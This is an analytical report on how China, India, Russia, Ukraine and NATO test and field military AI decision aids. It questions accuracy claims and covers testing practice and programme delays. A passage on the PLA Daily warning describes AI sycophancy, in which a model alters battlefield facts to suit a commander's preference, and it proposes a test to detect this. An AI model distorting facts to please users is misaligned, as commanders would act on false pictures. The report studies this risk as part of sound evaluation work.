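In April 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that a Chinese AI agent for battalion commanders was 43 per cent faster than humans. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces the claim to a paper published on 12 March in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. Bo Huang, of China's National University of Defense Technology, led the research. Romanian outlet Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* credits the *South China Morning Post* for the story. Other outlets repeat much the same details, so their reports can't be counted as independent confirmation.

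The agent combines a language model with current battlefield data, mainly to identify information the commander needs but lacks. The researchers tested it in a simulated amphibious landing. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate* (2026) describes one episode in which the agent detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move, compared this with military doctrine and flagged that nobody had reported where the enemy's reserves were. Within seconds it proposed sending reconnaissance units to look for them.

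The human side was five military experts with an average of 12 years' service and experience researching amphibious warfare. They did not necessarily command battalions.

The outlets disagree about what became 43 per cent faster:

| Account | What was faster | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| CW Pakistan, headline | The system's decisions | Human commanders |
| CW Pakistan and Digi24, in the text | The command team | The team "before" |
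| Фокус | The AI's decisions | Humans |
| La República | The OODA loop | Not stated |

In Ukraine, Фокус published *Китайский военный ИИ превзошел командиров-людей во время десантной операции* ("Chinese military AI outperformed human commanders during a landing operation"). The comparison was most likely with the team's own earlier speed, because the agent advises commanders and a landing force still needs people to act on the advice. If so, the experiment showed that a team with the agent was faster than a team without it, a less dramatic but more useful finding than the headline.

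The 43 per cent figure is also ambiguous. A ten-minute decision would take 5.7 minutes if the agent cut the time by 43 per cent, but about 7 minutes if it raised the team's speed by 43 per cent.

Neither figure shows whether the decisions were good, since a team could also save time by approving every recommendation without reading it. The only accuracy figure in these accounts is for memory. The agent recalled vital data more than 90 per cent of the time while communications were jammed. At a rate of 90 per cent, if errors are independent, an agent that needs five pieces of data for a decision will recall all five correctly only about 59 per cent of the time.

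The agent correctly noticed the missing reserves, but this is only one case. An agent that always warned of hidden reserves would have caught them too, while sending reconnaissance units on many pointless trips. Readers also need to know how many false alarms the agent raised to judge its performance.

The researchers acknowledged some limits. La República reports that the agent depends heavily on historical data and may struggle with unprecedented situations. According to Фокус, the researchers trained it for coastal operations, and nobody has tested it in cities or mountains. A landing on Taiwan could lead to fighting in both.

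Digi24 also describes a "cold start" problem, in which the agent has no point of reference if a commander is new or has no recorded decisions. New commanders probably need the most help. The agent also seems to use a commander's past decisions as a guide, so it may reproduce his habits, which would make it less able to compensate for officers whose judgement the PLA doubts.

The claim that the PLA has deployed the agent is weaker still. The *South China Morning Post* headline is *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, but the wording in the text is "reportedly deployed". CW Pakistan reports more specifically that the developers have embedded the agent in a command platform capable of supporting battalion-level operations. Engineers can do that in a laboratory, so it doesn't establish that any battalion has received the agent for real operations.

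The newspaper's reporting on this journal has been disputed before. In January 2024 it reported, citing another paper there, that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, one of the companies it named, fell 11.5 per cent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the paper was vague and badly written, described no such experiment and showed no link with the PLA. The 2026 paper may be much better, and its authors do have a clear military affiliation, but it is probably evidence only of a working prototype that did well in one kind of simulated battle.

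### Two lessons from Iran

The PLA paid close attention to the American use of AI against Iran. In April 2026 a Chinese military commentary said that the war showed the "strategic value" of AI and that it was inevitable and necessary for the PLA to embrace it, according to the *South China Morning Post* summary that Loosley (2026) circulated in *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*. These commentators had no more public evidence than anyone else of how often the software was wrong.

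Other Chinese analysts pointed to American weaknesses. The Star's *'New form of war'* (2026) reports that Iranian air defences exploited gaps in American electronic warfare, and that even the F-35 stealth fighter suffered losses. It also raises the question of how the United States would fare against China, whose researchers have used AI to design radio signals that are harder to jam. In experiments at the National University of Defense Technology, these signals reportedly cut the error rate under heavy jamming from one in 100 to one in 10,000. This result is much easier to verify than the battalion agent's, because the experimenters know what they transmitted and can count the errors in what was received.

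In March 2026, China's defence ministry warned the United States against letting AI "determine life and death" on the battlefield. The warning doesn't strictly contradict the PLA's purchases, since a person still formally makes the decision when software only advises. But the Pentagon could make the same argument about Maven, and the warning isn't evidence that China checks its own systems more carefully than the United States does.

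Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA's quick prototyping should further motivate American leaders to reform defence purchasing. PLA commentators likewise treat American operations as a reason for China to adopt AI.

### What Chinese experts worry about

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published between 2020 and 2022, and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. Many of their concerns would be familiar at the Pentagon, including cyber security, communications in an intense war and whether commanders can trust AI. Some writers feared that unreliable systems could attack their own side, kill civilians or escalate a war.

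Bresnick thinks some of the other problems the experts raised may matter especially for the PLA. They doubted that it could collect and manage enough military data or build good enough sensors. They also thought its military standards and its testing and evaluation were not robust enough.

These articles are the most direct evidence that Chinese testing has been weak, and their authors had reason to understate the problem, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. But the articles are several years old, and most predate ChatGPT. Bresnick doesn't claim that their authors influence the PLA, and some may know little about its secret programmes. The articles also don't show that China tests less than the United States, where official auditors and former officers have made similar complaints.

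Newer Chinese papers on language models suggest that the problems persist. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* describes the shortage of well-labelled military intelligence data as a persistent limitation. *BA-GPT*, which presents a question-answering system for the battlefield, warns that a model's credibility is undermined by hallucination, its tendency to make things up. Researchers proposing a method naturally stress the problem it is meant to solve, so these papers do not prove that the PLA is alarmed. *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* is blunter, concluding that ChatGPT-like tools could greatly improve intelligence but might also have catastrophic consequences.

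In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, published *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system*, a standard that took effect the same day. A common standard could make tests in different simulators easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that any simulator resembles a real war.

Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that in June *PLA Daily* called for action against the "severe threat" of models that alter facts to suit a user's biases. An ordinary trial can miss this fault, because officers tend to be satisfied with a tool that agrees with them. A better test is to give the software the same battlefield scenario twice, first with a note that the commander favours an attack and then with a note that he favours waiting. If its account of the enemy changes, the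 tool is altering facts to match his preference. The battalion agent should have to pass such a test if it learns from its commander's earlier decisions.

### Is the PLA hasty or selective?

The PLA has reason to adopt AI quickly because it wants to overtake the United States, thinks AI offers an unusual chance to do so, and hopes software will make up for officers it doesn't fully trust. Its own experts have called its testing weak. *PLA Daily* has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that this promise may no longer hold.

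But much of the evidence suggests that China's military experiments widely and is slow to commit. It spends little on each project and often prefers established suppliers. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA college had built a "virtual commander" and given it supreme authority in large computer war games, but confined it strictly to the laboratory. This is a sensible way to study software that is too immature to advise a real headquarters. The developers wrote about the risks of AI as well as its potential.

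The Communist Party's control of the PLA could slow adoption or speed it up. Many people expect it to slow adoption, because a party that insists on commanding the army won't readily let an algorithm influence its orders. But leaders who distrust their officers may prefer software that gives every battalion the same approved answer, and if Xi demands faster progress, a colonel may find it hard to ask for another year of tests. Because control is centralized, the PLA's pace depends heavily on what a few people want, which outsiders know little about.

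On balance, the selective reading better fits the public evidence on prototype purchases. There is hardly any evidence either way on fielding. When the Pentagon halved its operational test office, congressional auditors published the staff numbers for each branch. No comparable account of the PLA's testers is public, so a similar cut in China could go unnoticed abroad. Foreign analysts have to look for indirect signs in the PLA's purchases. Orders for labelled sonar recordings and independent evaluations would suggest that the PLA is checking what it buys, while a large order for a planning tool within weeks of the prototype's delivery would suggest that it is not.

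## How have India, Russia, Ukraine and the buyers of foreign systems proceeded?

India, Russia and Ukraine, unlike China, have fought recent wars in which they could try their software. Officials in all three countries have made claims about how well their decision aids performed. NATO, by contrast, bought the American system, Maven, in 2025.

### India: 94 per cent of what?

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, in what India calls Operation Sindoor. That October, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the Indian Army's information systems during the fighting, described the Army's use of AI to reporters. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the Army combined about 23 applications to give a common picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. AI tools merged data from many sensors, assessed threats and reviewed the previous three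 hours of fighting. A weather application helped artillery crews aim at long range.

The most ambitious application tracked Pakistani units by their electronic emissions. It is probably the Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS) listed in ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*. The Army trained its model on 26 years of signals data, including which unit each piece of equipment had belonged to. The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor* adds that the commander had live feeds from sensors, drones, radars and satellites on a single screen.

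A single screen of this kind is also the main idea behind Maven, but Sahni stressed that the Army's tools were home-grown and used its own data, so if India copied anything, it was the concept. None of these accounts says when the Army first asked for the tools, so the time from request to use is unknown.

The accounts of accuracy differ slightly. Rediff quotes Sahni as claiming "over 90 per cent" for tracking Pakistani sensors and the units they belonged to. The Tribune gives more than 94 per cent for locating targets. In ThePrint's quotation, 94 per cent accuracy let the Army "pinpoint" where a gun or missile unit would be on the border. Nobody reports the number of cases, or whether "pinpoint" meant within ten metres or two kilometres. The 94 per cent could mean at least four things:

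- Of the positions that the software reported, 94 per cent held the equipment it named. This leaves out everything it missed.
- Of all the Pakistani equipment in the area, the software found 94 per cent. This leaves out false alarms.
- Of the signals it picked up, the software matched 94 per cent to the right unit. A howitzer crew that stays off the radio never enters the count.
- Of all the places it assessed, the software was right about 94 per cent. If only one place in 20 holds any equipment, a program that always answers "empty" scores 95.

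These meanings have very different consequences for a commander. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible gun positions along the border hold a gun. If the software is right about 94 per cent of the occupied positions and 94 per cent of the empty ones, it finds 47 of the 50 guns but also reports guns at 57 of the 950 empty positions. A commander who fired at all 104 reported positions would hit more empty positions than guns.

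The number of cases matters too. If the Army checked 50 and the software got 47 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83 to 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The Army also needed to know the right answers. It may have taken them from old records, which is easy but doesn't show how the model performs in a live war. Or it may have checked positions by drone or satellite during the fighting, which is more convincing but covers only the places where somebody looked.

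It is unclear which version of the software the figure describes. The Tribune reports that the Army modified its electronic-intelligence application "in record time" during the operation, so commanders may not have used the same version throughout. Sahni was more cautious about infantry, which is harder to track by its emissions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*, he said the Army had used "reasonably assured models", satellites and live feeds to find infantry.

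Indian officials made an even stronger claim about air defence. *Battlefield of the future*, by Mehndiratta and Suryavanshi, repeats a government statement that Akashteer, the Army's automated system for controlling its air defences, intercepted every incoming projectile on 9 and 10 May. If there were 50 projectiles, a perfect record is consistent with an underlying miss rate of up to 6 per cent, and if there were 500, of up to 0.6 per cent. Indian gunners could also shoot down targets before they had Akashteer, so even knowing the number of projectiles would not show how much the software added.

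### Testing AI like a weapon

Nine months after Sindoor, another Indian general publicly asked whether the Army was testing such systems hard enough. The Indian Express' *India must institutionalise human control over AI systems for military use* quotes Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, deputy chief of the Army staff for information systems and training, as telling a summit in Delhi that an AI-enabled system "is not a software, it's a weapon". He wanted the Army to put such systems through trials and field them in contested conditions before relying on them. He warned that a model trained in a laboratory on clear satellite images could fail on real battlefield images. He also worried that a commander who ordered a wrong strike could excuse himself by citing the machine's 90 per cent accuracy.

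His question suggests that the Army did not yet routinely put its AI through weapons-style trials, although he may only have been arguing for a policy that it already meant to adopt. Treating software as a weapon would at least force someone to define its purpose and conditions of use. Unlike a gun, however, an application can change after its trials if engineers modify it during an operation, so the Army would also need a rule about when to repeat them.

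The Army set a finishing date for its planned language model before the test results were known. Sahni said in October 2025 that the model would be fully functional in six months, "post testing and validation". When his successor at information systems, Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, spoke to a defence magazine in January 2026, Ekam, apparently the same model, was still in development (Bhattacharjya, 2026, *The future in the present*). So were large tools for forecasting the outcome of operations. These tools depend on consistent data from every formation, and the Army was still digitising its paper records. It is unknown whether the Army met the April deadline, but it was evidently not claiming in January that everything was ready.

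A February 2026 report by the Council for Strategic and Defence Research, quoted in Financial Express, found that India had sped up deployment since Operation Sindoor while keeping performance figures classified. It put dedicated funding at 400 crore rupees a year (roughly $48 million). That money has to cover many projects, and a test range competes for it with new applications that are easier to publicize.

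India may well have tested ECAS thoroughly in secret, but all it has published is an impressive percentage from one general and a good account from another of what should support such a figure.

### Russia tests, fails and carries on

Russia's record is longer and more embarrassing. In 2000 President Putin ordered the defence industry to develop a Unified System for Command and Control at the Tactical Level (ESU TZ), which was supposed to connect a brigade's commanders and units through digital maps, messages and orders. It was automated command software more than AI in today's sense, but it raised the same questions about testing.

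Russia's model was Western "network-centric" warfare, in which sensors, commanders and weapons share data over one network. McDermott and Bartles (2020), in *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*, write that the General Staff hoped to produce orders as quickly as leading NATO militaries. The 2008 war with Georgia made this urgent by exposing how poor Russian communications were. Vitaly Shlykov, a retired colonel whom they call the intellectual father of the reforms that followed, told McDermott that senior officers didn't understand the concept very well, but understood it well enough to "put fire under" the defence industry. So the General Staff was partly using the Western idea to hurry its own suppliers, which it could do even if the Russian version didn't work.

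Russian Defence Minister Anatoly Serdyukov promised that automated command would outperform the existing system by a factor of 3.5, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Command and Control*, although he had no working system to measure.

The Army then tested ESU TZ repeatedly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Launches Investigation into Failed Automated Command and Control System* lists trials in three exercises in 2009 and in one large exercise in each of the next three years, as well as work with a brigade at Alabino, near Moscow. Officers complained early on that the screen had too many icons. Others said off the record that they doubted the system would survive in combat, and the General Staff feared that an enemy could disable it with electronic warfare.

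*Russian Automated Command and Control* (McDermott, 2011) reports that the ministry classified that year's brigade test, which involved 1,700 pieces of equipment, and hid the results for a time. The chief designer was confident that the military would accept the system by the end of the year.

In September 2012 the same brigade used ESU TZ in an exercise called Kavkaz, against an airborne regiment that played the enemy. Staff officers said that the brigade couldn't cope with its mission even in training. McDermott and Bartles write that a report to the General Staff listed more than 200 flaws and attributed 160 of them to human error. The designers objected that many of the soldiers were conscripts with a month or two of service, who couldn't possibly master the equipment.

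The designers were right that a trial with untrained users can't show how trained ones would perform. But Russian conscripts serve for only a year, so a brigade always has many new soldiers, and a system that needs experienced users does not suit that army. The label "human error" is also too lenient. If ordinary users cause most of the faults in a decision aid, either the software is too hard to use or the training is too short.

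The General Staff recommended cancelling the contract. Dmitry Rogozin, the minister who ordered an inquiry into the delays, won the developers more time, and the Army put more effort into training. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Armed Forces Await Automated Command and Control* reports that no brigade was now due to use the system before 2015. The ministry and the General Staff judged the tests at the Kavkaz 2016 exercise successful. In 2020, McDermott and Bartles cautiously inferred that the developers had fixed some or all of the technical faults.

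CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* states that ESU TZ had entered production by 2018 but never lived up to its promise. Field reports from the full-scale war in Ukraine described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and weak resistance to electronic warfare. Russian officers had worried about that last weakness before 2012. Their tests had revealed it, or at least given them reason to suspect it, yet the system went into production without a convincing fix.

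Russia took about 18 years to go from order to production, and there are more public signs of testing than India has shown for ECAS. This counts against the view that catching-up states fail because they don't test. Russia's failure came after the testing, when officials decided what to do with bad results, and perhaps again in 2016, when the people who wanted the system to succeed also judged the exercise. CSIS adds that Russian developers often start without complete information on what users need, because the ministry still gathers requirements largely through paper questionnaires.

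### Svod and the volunteers

While the official system struggled, Russian soldiers planned attacks with AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Both were quick to adopt, but nobody had checked that they were suitable for war. Russia banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted its own units. In early 2025 somebody circulated a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware that copied users' locations and files.

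Developers whom CSIS could not identify made a better product, a pair of linked programs called Glaz and Groza. A drone operator puts the crosshair on a target in Glaz, which extracts the coordinates and sends them to Groza on another soldier's tablet. Groza calculates how to aim the gun. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza calculates a correction. CSIS dates the development to 2023 and the first pilot versions in units to early 2024. By August 2025, drone and artillery units were using the software widely.

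According to CSIS, Glaz/Groza cut the time between detecting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. Operators can check its calculations within a minute by seeing where each shell lands, which users of planning software cannot do. But if the operator has mistaken a tractor for a howitzer, the shell still lands where Groza calculated, and the correction loop shows no error.

In August 2025 Russian Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, a system in development since 2024 that is meant to give everyone from platoon level up a shared, secure picture of the battlefield. www1.ru (2025) reports that the "Center" group of forces tried it in combat that year and that the ministry judged the trial successful. 112.ua reports a planned rollout starting in April 2026 with battalions of two armies and reaching the whole force by September 2026.

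*Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, by a staff officer at the NATO-accredited research centre C2COE, describes Svod's purpose as very close to that of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield system, and says Svod's AI seems mainly to filter data and rank targets. Both armies want the same things from the same sort of drones, so similar aims don't prove that Russia copied Delta. But early in 2025 Russian military scholars used Delta as a benchmark, and put Russia 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. Ukrainian military sources also told CSIS about a Russian program called Astra-M that looks like Delta. Russia first set out to catch up with the United States, but in this capability it came to be trying to catch up with Ukraine.

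Russia also seems to want Svod for the same reason China wants its decision aids. According to a *Forbes* analysis reported by United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, Svod should compensate for rigid command and a shortage of experienced junior officers.

The only public evidence that Svod works is that the ministry that ordered it called it successful, as it did with ESU TZ in 2016. Svod was tried in a real war, which is far more demanding than an exercise, and the trial unit had every reason to complain about bad software. Still, the ministry announced a rollout date within months of the trial, and nobody outside knows how many faults were found or whether the network kept working under jamming. ESU TZ was vulnerable to jamming, and the NATO paper warns that Svod could be too if it relies on central servers or satellite links.

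Russia has started to collect better data. In 2025 the military began linking each drone video to the pilot's personal number, partly to stop people from falsifying results. CSIS writes that this eliminates the opportunity to cheat, but that seems too hopeful, because a pilot could still take credit for hitting a tank that was already out of action.

### What the front line can and cannot teach Delta

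Ukraine built Delta for a war it was already fighting. Janes reports that a Ukrainian defence innovation centre created it with Aerorozvidka, a non-governmental organisation. It runs on laptops, tablets and phones. As defence minister, Denys Shmyhal ordered it introduced at all levels of the armed forces and said it helped destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. An AI component helps identify Russian equipment in real time.

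Ukraine took the general idea of a shared digital picture of the battlefield from the West, but by 2025 others were copying its Delta system. Delta's developers worked more directly with users than those of Russia's large programme did. According to CSIS, volunteers and civilian engineers on both sides of the front adapt commercial technology faster than state institutes can.

Delta also records what happens after a decision. In December 2025 the defence ministry added a way to plan and report missions by ground robots that carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. According to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026), 82 units joined within two weeks and the system verified 4,300 supply missions, about 300 a day. A tester who needs 299 failure-free trials to show a failure rate below 1 per cent could, at that pace, have them by the next morning. Frequent updates are much less of a problem for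 an army that can repeat the whole test in a day. (These missions test robots and their crews, not recommendations to a commander, but they show how much data a country at war can collect.)

Users at the front are very good at finding faults that affect them immediately. If a map freezes, a menu is too slow or a coordinate is 200 metres off, somebody will complain within the hour. They also test the system against a real enemy who jams and deceives, which no exercise fully reproduces.

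They are less able to notice targets that the software never showed them. Suppose it marks 100 objects as howitzers. A brigade attacks 60 of them, gets usable video of 50 strikes and confirms that 45 of those targets were howitzers. The recorded success rate is 90 per cent, but it excludes the 40 objects that the brigade did not attack and the ten whose strikes produced no usable video. If half of those 50 objects were howitzers, the software marked only 70 of the 100 correctly. The record also omits any howitzers that the software failed to mark, which can still fire.

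The record also depends on who reports. Delta awards points for verified missions, so a unit has more reason to log a success than a failure. Soldiers misdirected by the software may have been killed before they could report it. Local residents, who suffer most from a wrong target, cannot log errors because they have no access to the system.

AI decision-support systems get less feedback at higher levels of command. Ukraine's defence ministry founded an AI centre in March 2026, and its head, Danylo Tsvok, wants one system to recommend decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reports that he expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years. Developers can check front-line targets by the thousand, but a headquarters that asks for one major plan a week would need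 more than a year to collect 59 cases. That would be enough to show a failure rate below 5 per cent if every plan succeeded and everyone agreed on what counted as success. By then the developers would have changed the system many times. Ukraine's success at the lower levels is a good reason to attempt this, but it is weak evidence that the system will work at the upper levels.

Foreign admirers of Ukraine's software tend to hear about its speed. Bhattacharjya quotes Raj Shukla, a retired Indian lieutenant general, who credits Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, with building software for Ukraine that cut decision-making to "nanoseconds", which can't be literally true. Shukla also says that Ukraine can hit anything that moves along 600 or 700 kilometres of front within five or six minutes, but he gives no figure for how often it hits the wrong target. He would like India to have the same capability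 on its borders with Pakistan and China. That may be possible, but India would need to test it in the Himalayas before assuming it would work there.

### What can a buyer test?

Buying a finished system is the quickest route. In March 2025, NATO's procurement agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the process took only six months from stating the requirement to buying the system. It is not known what tests, if any, NATO ran in that time, or what the results were.

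A buyer gets software that another military has used in war, which should be some evidence that it works. But the vendor controls the model, and the United States holds the combat data. The buyer can't inspect how the developers trained the model or read the classified reports on where it fails. It also can't tell from the outside whether this month's version is the same one that impressed it last month.

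A buyer can still test the software's output. NATO's armies have their own drone footage and analysts. They could label some images of Baltic forest in winter, run them through the software, and give their analysts the same task. A test with about 54 images each for the software and the analysts would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as the one published for Maven in 2024 (60 per cent against 84 for human analysts), and could be finished in a day. Detecting a gap of four points, between 80 and 84 per cent, would take about 1,450 images each.

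A buyer can also observe its own officers working with and without the software. This may be the most useful test, because the vendor's American customer can't do it for the buyer. American officers differ in their training, their rules for attacking and how readily they trust software.

Much of the rest depends on the contract. A buyer can insist on notice before the vendor changes the model, the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one, and access to records of what the software recommended. It has to ask for these terms before signing, because a threat to stop using the product isn't very believable once a headquarters has reorganised its work around it. Members of an alliance may also disagree about what counts as an acceptable error, and a version tested with one country's data may do badly with another's.

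Testing a vendor's software properly also means giving it access to secret data, which India was unwilling to do with a foreign company. In NDTV's *View Was To Go With Palantir*, Defence Secretary Rajesh Kumar Singh said the government had felt "a temptation at one stage" to take a global partner such as Palantir. He said it chose Indian companies instead because the work was too critical and a global partnership would have meant sharing too much data.

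India's decision makes testing easier in one way, because India can inspect its own models, retrain them and forbid changes to them. But India also gives up whatever the Americans have learned from years of using Maven. An Indian supplier might be just as reluctant to report faults as a foreign one, but the Army can at least send someone to check for them.

### The four routes side by side

| State or alliance | System | Dates | Public test evidence |
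|---|---|---|---|
| India | ECAS and related applications | Requirement unknown; used in combat May 2025 | Claims of over 90 and 94 per cent accuracy; number of cases and method unknown |
| India | Army language model | Promised for about April 2026; completion unknown | Unknown |
| Russia | ESU TZ | Ordered 2000; in production by 2018 | More than 200 flaws in 2012; officially successful in 2016; reported failures in the field |
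| Russia | Glaz/Groza | Developed 2023; pilots early 2024; widespread by August 2025 | Faster strikes reported; error rate unknown |
| Russia | Svod | Development from 2024; rollout planned for April to September 2026; completion unknown | Combat trial officially successful; results unknown |
| Ukraine | Delta | In use by early 2025; later ordered for all levels | Counts of targets and verified missions; error rate unknown |
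| NATO | Maven | Bought March 2025, six months after the requirement | Unknown |

The clearest contrast in the table is between two Russian systems. ESU TZ, which was supposed to connect everything in a brigade, took 18 years to enter production. Glaz/Groza, which only had to help a gun hit what a drone could see, reached its first units in about one year. Narrow tools are easier to finish and check, which fits Horowitz's expectation that software spreads fastest when an army has to change least to use it. But Russia was already at war when volunteers wrote Glaz/Groza, so urgency may explain as much of the difference as scope does.

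Ukraine fields systems early and keeps measuring them. Russia measured ESU TZ for years and then overrode its testers. Any testing by India and NATO happened out of public view, so we can't tell how thorough it was. None of the four shows a simple trade of testing for speed. In all four, the organisation that wants the system tends to be the one that announces how well it performed, and it leaves out how often the system was wrong. Americans reading about Maven complain of the same problem.

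Detailed evidence of failure exists only for Russia's ESU TZ, because Russian officers complained to journalists and someone counted the flaws. Ranking these militaries by their published test results would therefore put Russia last, partly because it has admitted more than the others.

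## What shortens testing inside a defence ministry?

Officials who want less testing usually say it delays equipment the troops need. Hegseth made this argument when he listed test and evaluation among his "blockers". The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had already looked into how often testing causes such delays.

### Do tests cause delays or reveal them?

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covers 115 American programmes that ran from about six months to 15 years late. It separates problems in running a test, such as a missing target or a faulty instrument, from faults that a test found in the system. Most programmes had several causes of delay, so the shares of programmes affected by each cause add up to more than 100 per cent.

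| Cause of delay | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that testing found | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Trouble carrying out tests | 26 | 23% |

None of the 26 was late only because of trouble with tests. In 2011 Michael Gilmore, then DOT&E's director, had found one such case among 67 programmes, in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*. In that case, the Army postponed its test of FBCB2, a command system for brigades, by a year because the unit due to try it had deployed. The 2014 study lists a second cause for that delay, so sorting delays by cause involves some judgement.

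DOT&E also had an interest in the answer. Inside Defense noted that the study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. But others reached similar conclusions. The Pentagon's chief weapons buyer co-signed a 2011 memo saying that faults found in tests caused much longer delays than the testing did (quoted in *DoD testers not to blame for delays*, 2011). GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that the office's oversight led to few serious disputes and only limited increases in cost and schedule.

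Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) describes one exception. GAO expects the newest version of the Navy's main destroyer to become operational about three years late because of changes to the operational test plans.

The study also measures delay against a published schedule, so a year of planned testing doesn't count as delay. It therefore can't rule out that skipping tests would save a ministry time. But it does show that in 87 of these programmes, a ministry that skipped testing would have received a system with a fault serious enough to delay the programme.

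### Buying before the tests are over

Many ministries buy or field a system while testing continues, a practice called concurrency. The manufacturer that built the test models doesn't want to leave its workers and machinery idle. The ministry has money this year that it may not have next year, so it orders a small batch, and then another. Each batch gives more people a reason to defend the system. If testers then find a fault, the ministry has to repair everything it has already bought or live with the fault.

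DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft set of case histories, describes how this went for several American weapons.

| System | Bought or fielded | Testing at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, a networked landmine system | 66 systems in 2009 | Judged neither effective nor suitable in March 2009 | Passed in November 2012; units reported little use of the early systems |
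| Precision Guidance Kit, a GPS fuze for shells | About 1,300 in 2013 | Reliability tests passed; full operational test still to come | Passed in May 2015 |
| Stryker Mobile Gun System, an armoured vehicle | 138 vehicles | 23 deficiencies listed in 2008 | Army declined to buy more in 2013 |
| THAAD, a missile-defence system | Two batteries in fiscal 2012 | Some tests and repairs unfinished | Army expected to settle the last conditions in fiscal 2018 |

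The fuze did best because the Army had already made it reliable. In tests in 2009 and 2010 it worked 63 per cent of the time, short of the planned 87 per cent, so the Army redesigned it before sending any to the troops. Concurrency caused more trouble for the Stryker, because the Army could not repair 138 vehicles with a software update.

Software developers can do that, so concurrency is much easier to defend for a decision aid. The calculation in the section on race models also favoured early fielding, provided testing continued. But a programme office that has delivered its product is under less pressure to pay for more tests. POGO's *F-35 Still No Finish Line in Sight* describes how the F-35 office proposed to end the fighter's development phase and move the unfinished work into rolling upgrades. DOT&E called this plan "not executable due to inadequate test resources". Developers of AI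 software also work in rolling upgrades, so a ministry that buys their software could face the same shortage of test resources every month.

### Deadlines, careers and the testers' boss

Deadlines shorten testing because testing comes last. If a minister has announced a date and development overruns, the only time left to cut is the time set aside for testing. *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation*, a 1979 GAO report, examined weapon systems worth an estimated $12 billion and found this pattern. As costs grew and schedules slipped, the agencies in charge cut back critical tests and the hardware for them without formally weighing the risks.

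Defence ministries can also let deadlines slip. The official responsible for approving the GPS fuze admitted that its 18-month development schedule was "aggressive", and the Army let it overrun by more than five years.

Officers' careers also discourage hard testing. The officer who runs a programme usually moves on after a few years. If a hard test goes badly, the bad result comes during his tenure, while his successor benefits from the repair. He therefore has a reason to prefer an easy test or to describe a poor result kindly. The GAO report found that officials skimped on testing partly because they believed a bad result might delay or endanger the programme. Rewards can create the same incentive, as when the Army rewarded Steckler's helicopter squadron for its commitment to an idea that didn't work in combat.

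The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that this problem is worse in China, where subordinates adjust their reports to what the leadership expects, and that military AI trained on such reports may learn the same optimism. Testing could miss that optimism if testers take their correct answers from the same reports. The institute gives no documented case, though, and fear doesn't always keep officers quiet. Russian officers reported more than 200 flaws in ESU TZ to a General Staff that had wanted the system for years.

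Testers who answer to the developer may test for the wrong things, even if they are honest. In developmental testing, engineers and programme staff try out a system while they are still building it. Spider's developmental testers concentrated on its technical requirements rather than on whether soldiers could operate it. Soldiers couldn't operate it in operational tests, and the Army needed seven more years to fix the problem.

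The 2014 study suggests that more independent tests catch faults that developmental testing misses. Developmental testing found faults that caused delays in 70 of the 115 late programmes, so testers close to the developer still catch many of them. Operational testing, which is more independent, found such faults in 49 programmes. In 17 of those, or about one in seven of all the late programmes, developmental testing had found none.

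### Scarce ranges and borrowed numbers

In the study, 16 of the 43 Navy programmes had trouble carrying out tests, compared with only 10 of the other 72. Naval testers need ships, crews and realistic targets, and often had to wait for them. Such shortages prolong testing until somebody decides to cut it to protect the schedule. THAAD's developers couldn't build practice targets fast enough, and two targets failed, which prevented flight tests in 2008 and 2009. The programme then dropped three flights from its plan but had to add one.

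Testers of decision aids need labelled recordings of enemy equipment and a headquarters with time to spare. One Pentagon programme for shared online services had trouble with its tests because too few people used it.

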